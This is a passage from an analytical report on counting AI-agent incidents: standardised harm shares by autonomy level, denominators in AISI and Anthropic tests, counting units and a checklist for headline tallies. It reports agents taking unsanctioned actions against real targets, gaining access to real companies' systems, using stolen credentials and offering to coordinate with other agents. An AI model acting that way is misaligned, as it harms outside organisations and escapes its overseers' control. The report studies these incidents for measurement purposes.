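The shares of records with realized harm are 8%, 8%, 24% and 54%. The differences partly reflect how the records reached the public, so they do not show that fully autonomous agents are nearly seven times as dangerous as assistants. Disclosures and demonstrations, which rarely involve harm at any level of autonomy, make up 76 of the 83 records for assistants but only 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous systems.

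Standardisation estimates what the shares would be if every level had the same mix of records. For each level, the analyst takes the share of harmful records within each of the four disclosure groups, multiplies it by that group's share of the whole collection, and adds the results. For fully autonomous systems within the 336 records, this gives:

(17/17 × 56/336) + (13/16 × 38/336) + (1/20 × 164/336) + (1/6 × 78/336) = 0.32

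Kumar and colleagues published standardised shares for all 487 records. The table also shows standardised shares calculated the same way for the 336 records, so readers can compare raw and standardised shares for the same records.

| Autonomy | Harm, in the wild and safety failures | Harm, disclosures and demonstrations | Raw share (336) | Standardised (336) | Standardised (487) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
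| Assistant | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 | 8% | 23% | 42% |
| Approval-gated | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 | 8% | 28% | 41% |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 | 24% | 22% | 34% |
| Fully autonomous | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 | 54% | 32% | 45% |

The gap between the highest and lowest shares shrinks from 46 points to about 10, and the shares no longer rise steadily. The remaining differences are sensitive to a few records. The approval-gated figure depends on two harmful records. The poisoned skill seems to be the only harmful demonstration among the 336, and relabelling it as harmless would lower the figure for fully autonomous systems from 32% to 28%.

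This doesn't show that autonomy is safe. If agents with more freedom cause more accidents, the Registry will contain more safety failures at that level of autonomy, and standardisation would remove this difference. Kumar and colleagues stress that their adjustment is descriptive and can't identify a cause. To measure the effect of autonomy, researchers would have to compare similar systems doing similar tasks and know how many there were of each.

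### Two counts that have a denominator

Laboratory tests avoid part of this problem because the tester knows how many runs there were. In the UK AISI's tests, 10 of 122 runs (8.2%) included unsanctioned actions.

Lebanon24, a Lebanese news site, reports that a laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, relaying an article sponsored by a security company. The numbers match Anthropic's July post, but Anthropic counted the six runs as three incidents because one model attacked the same company in four of them. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500.

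AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's. The two are nevertheless not comparable, because almost everything about them differs.

| | AISI | Anthropic's July review |
|---|---|---|
| What counted | An agent took unsanctioned action against a real target, even if it failed | A model gained access to a real organisation's systems |
| Runs in the denominator | Runs of one challenge on two simulated networks | Many evaluations in which Claude could have obtained internet access |
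| Internet access | Deliberately on | On by mistake in the tests that led to incidents |
| What the agent knew | Nobody had told it to avoid the open internet or deceiving people | Its instructions wrongly stated that it had no internet access |
| Models | Seven models, including ones from Anthropic and OpenAI | Claude models only |
| Search | Automated scanning and expert reading of the runs | An AI-driven search that missed a fourth incident |

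The criteria for what to count may affect incident counts most. AISI's *Incident Report* counted failed attempts, which Anthropic's standard excludes. The most serious attempts in AISI's report all failed, so AISI might have reported far fewer than ten runs under Anthropic's standard.

An overall rate can also hide large differences between models. The AISI tests included 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 44 with five other models. One of the ten runs involved Sol, and the other nine apparently involved Mythos 5. That would make the rates 21% for Mythos 5, 3% for Sol and zero for the other five. A different choice of models would have changed the overall rate of 8.2% considerably.

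The ten runs were also not independent of each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused what it had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

Changing the denominator can make the same events look rare or common. After finding the fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Seven in 481 million is one in 69 million, roughly 2,900 times lower than the rate from July. The wider search included many transcripts unrelated to hacking, in which an agent had little reason to attack anyone, so the lower rate does not mean that Anthropic's models had improved by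 that factor.

A better denominator would be the number of runs in which an agent had a live connection and a task that gave it a reason to use that connection. The resulting rate would still apply only to tests without the usual safeguards.

### About 30 laboratory incidents, or over 80

TechRadar's opinion piece cites roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that laboratories disclosed, and a total of "most likely over 80" from its author's own tally of laboratory reports and documented instances. The article doesn't define what counts as one instance, so nobody else can check either figure.

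Both totals could be right. Here are three cases from the same summer, counted in three ways.

| Counting unit | Hugging Face breach | AISI tests | Anthropic's July review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Incident, as the organisation or press described it | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Agent or run involved | About 700 | 10 | 6 | About 716 |

Counting other units would give different totals. AISI catalogued 19 actions but explained that they were not separate incidents and that most came from one sustained effort. One of Anthropic's three incidents involved a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A count of victims might include all 15, while a count of intrusions might include only the security company whose credentials the model then used.

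The best unit for counting incidents depends on the purpose. A laboratory fixing its test environments should count causes. All of Anthropic's incidents, for example, stemmed from a single misunderstanding with one partner. An insurer should count the organisations harmed, and anyone studying how agents influence each other should count the agents. A difference between totals from two articles is not evidence of a trend if the articles count in different units.

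### Rules from aviation and data breaches

Older reporting systems have dealt with these problems for decades, and their operators limit what readers may conclude. NASA's voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) merges several reports of the same event into one. Even so, Kumar and colleagues note that NASA rules out using the reports to estimate a total or a stable trend. Pilots may report more because flying has become more dangerous or because somebody reminded them to report.

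The VERIS Community Database collects publicly disclosed data breaches. Its operators warn that legal requirements skew which breaches it contains. If hospitals must announce every breach and furniture shops don't have to, the database will hold more hospital breaches even if both are equally careless. AI indices could develop the same bias because the EU and California require some developers, but not others, to report serious incidents.

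Under these rules, one reliable record is still enough to show that a kind of failure can happen. Many records can show which mechanisms to test for, and a total without duplicates gives a rough minimum. If the Registry's sources are right, agents caused or contributed to real harm at least 87 times with no attacker involved.

Ranking companies by their number of records is misleading, because a company that investigates its own tests and publishes the results will look worse than one that doesn't investigate. Kumar and colleagues warn against such rankings for this reason, and add that successful safeguards are seldom reported. A list of failures therefore can't show how often a safeguard succeeds.

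### A checklist for headline counts

In February 2026, the security company PointGuard AI (2026) announced a tracker with "nearly 80" significant AI security incidents from 2025 and 2026, more than half of them from the first 90 days of 2026.

1. **What is one entry?** PointGuard includes demonstrated vulnerabilities as well as documented incidents, so the total isn't a number of attacks.
2. **Did anyone suffer harm?** A reader would need separate totals for realized harm and for flaws that researchers found. Without them, EchoLeak and a real theft count the same.
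3. **What period does it cover?** The announcement is dated 18 February, the 49th day of the year, so the first 90 days of 2026 were not over. If the company meant the most recent 90 days, the comparison with 2025 changes.
4. **Who collected the entries, and what do they gain?** PointGuard sells protection against the threats it counts. That doesn't make its entries false, but it is a reason to check a few of them.
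5. **Are the sources independent?** The company draws on the AI Incident Database and MIT's work, among others. Its total can't simply be added to theirs.
6. **Have the criteria or the search changed?** When a tracker is new, its staff may find recent cases more easily than old ones, which makes the latest months look worse.
7. **What is the denominator?** "More than half" describes the collection. To say that attacks became more likely, somebody would need to know how many AI systems were in use in each period.
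8. **Does the original source use the same unit?** In Anthropic's case, six runs became "six incidents" on the way to a news site.
9. **Would the result survive a different mix of records?** Leave out the largest source, or double the number of research demonstrations, and calculate the figure again. If it changes as much as the Registry's 38% does, it describes who published and not how dangerous the systems are.
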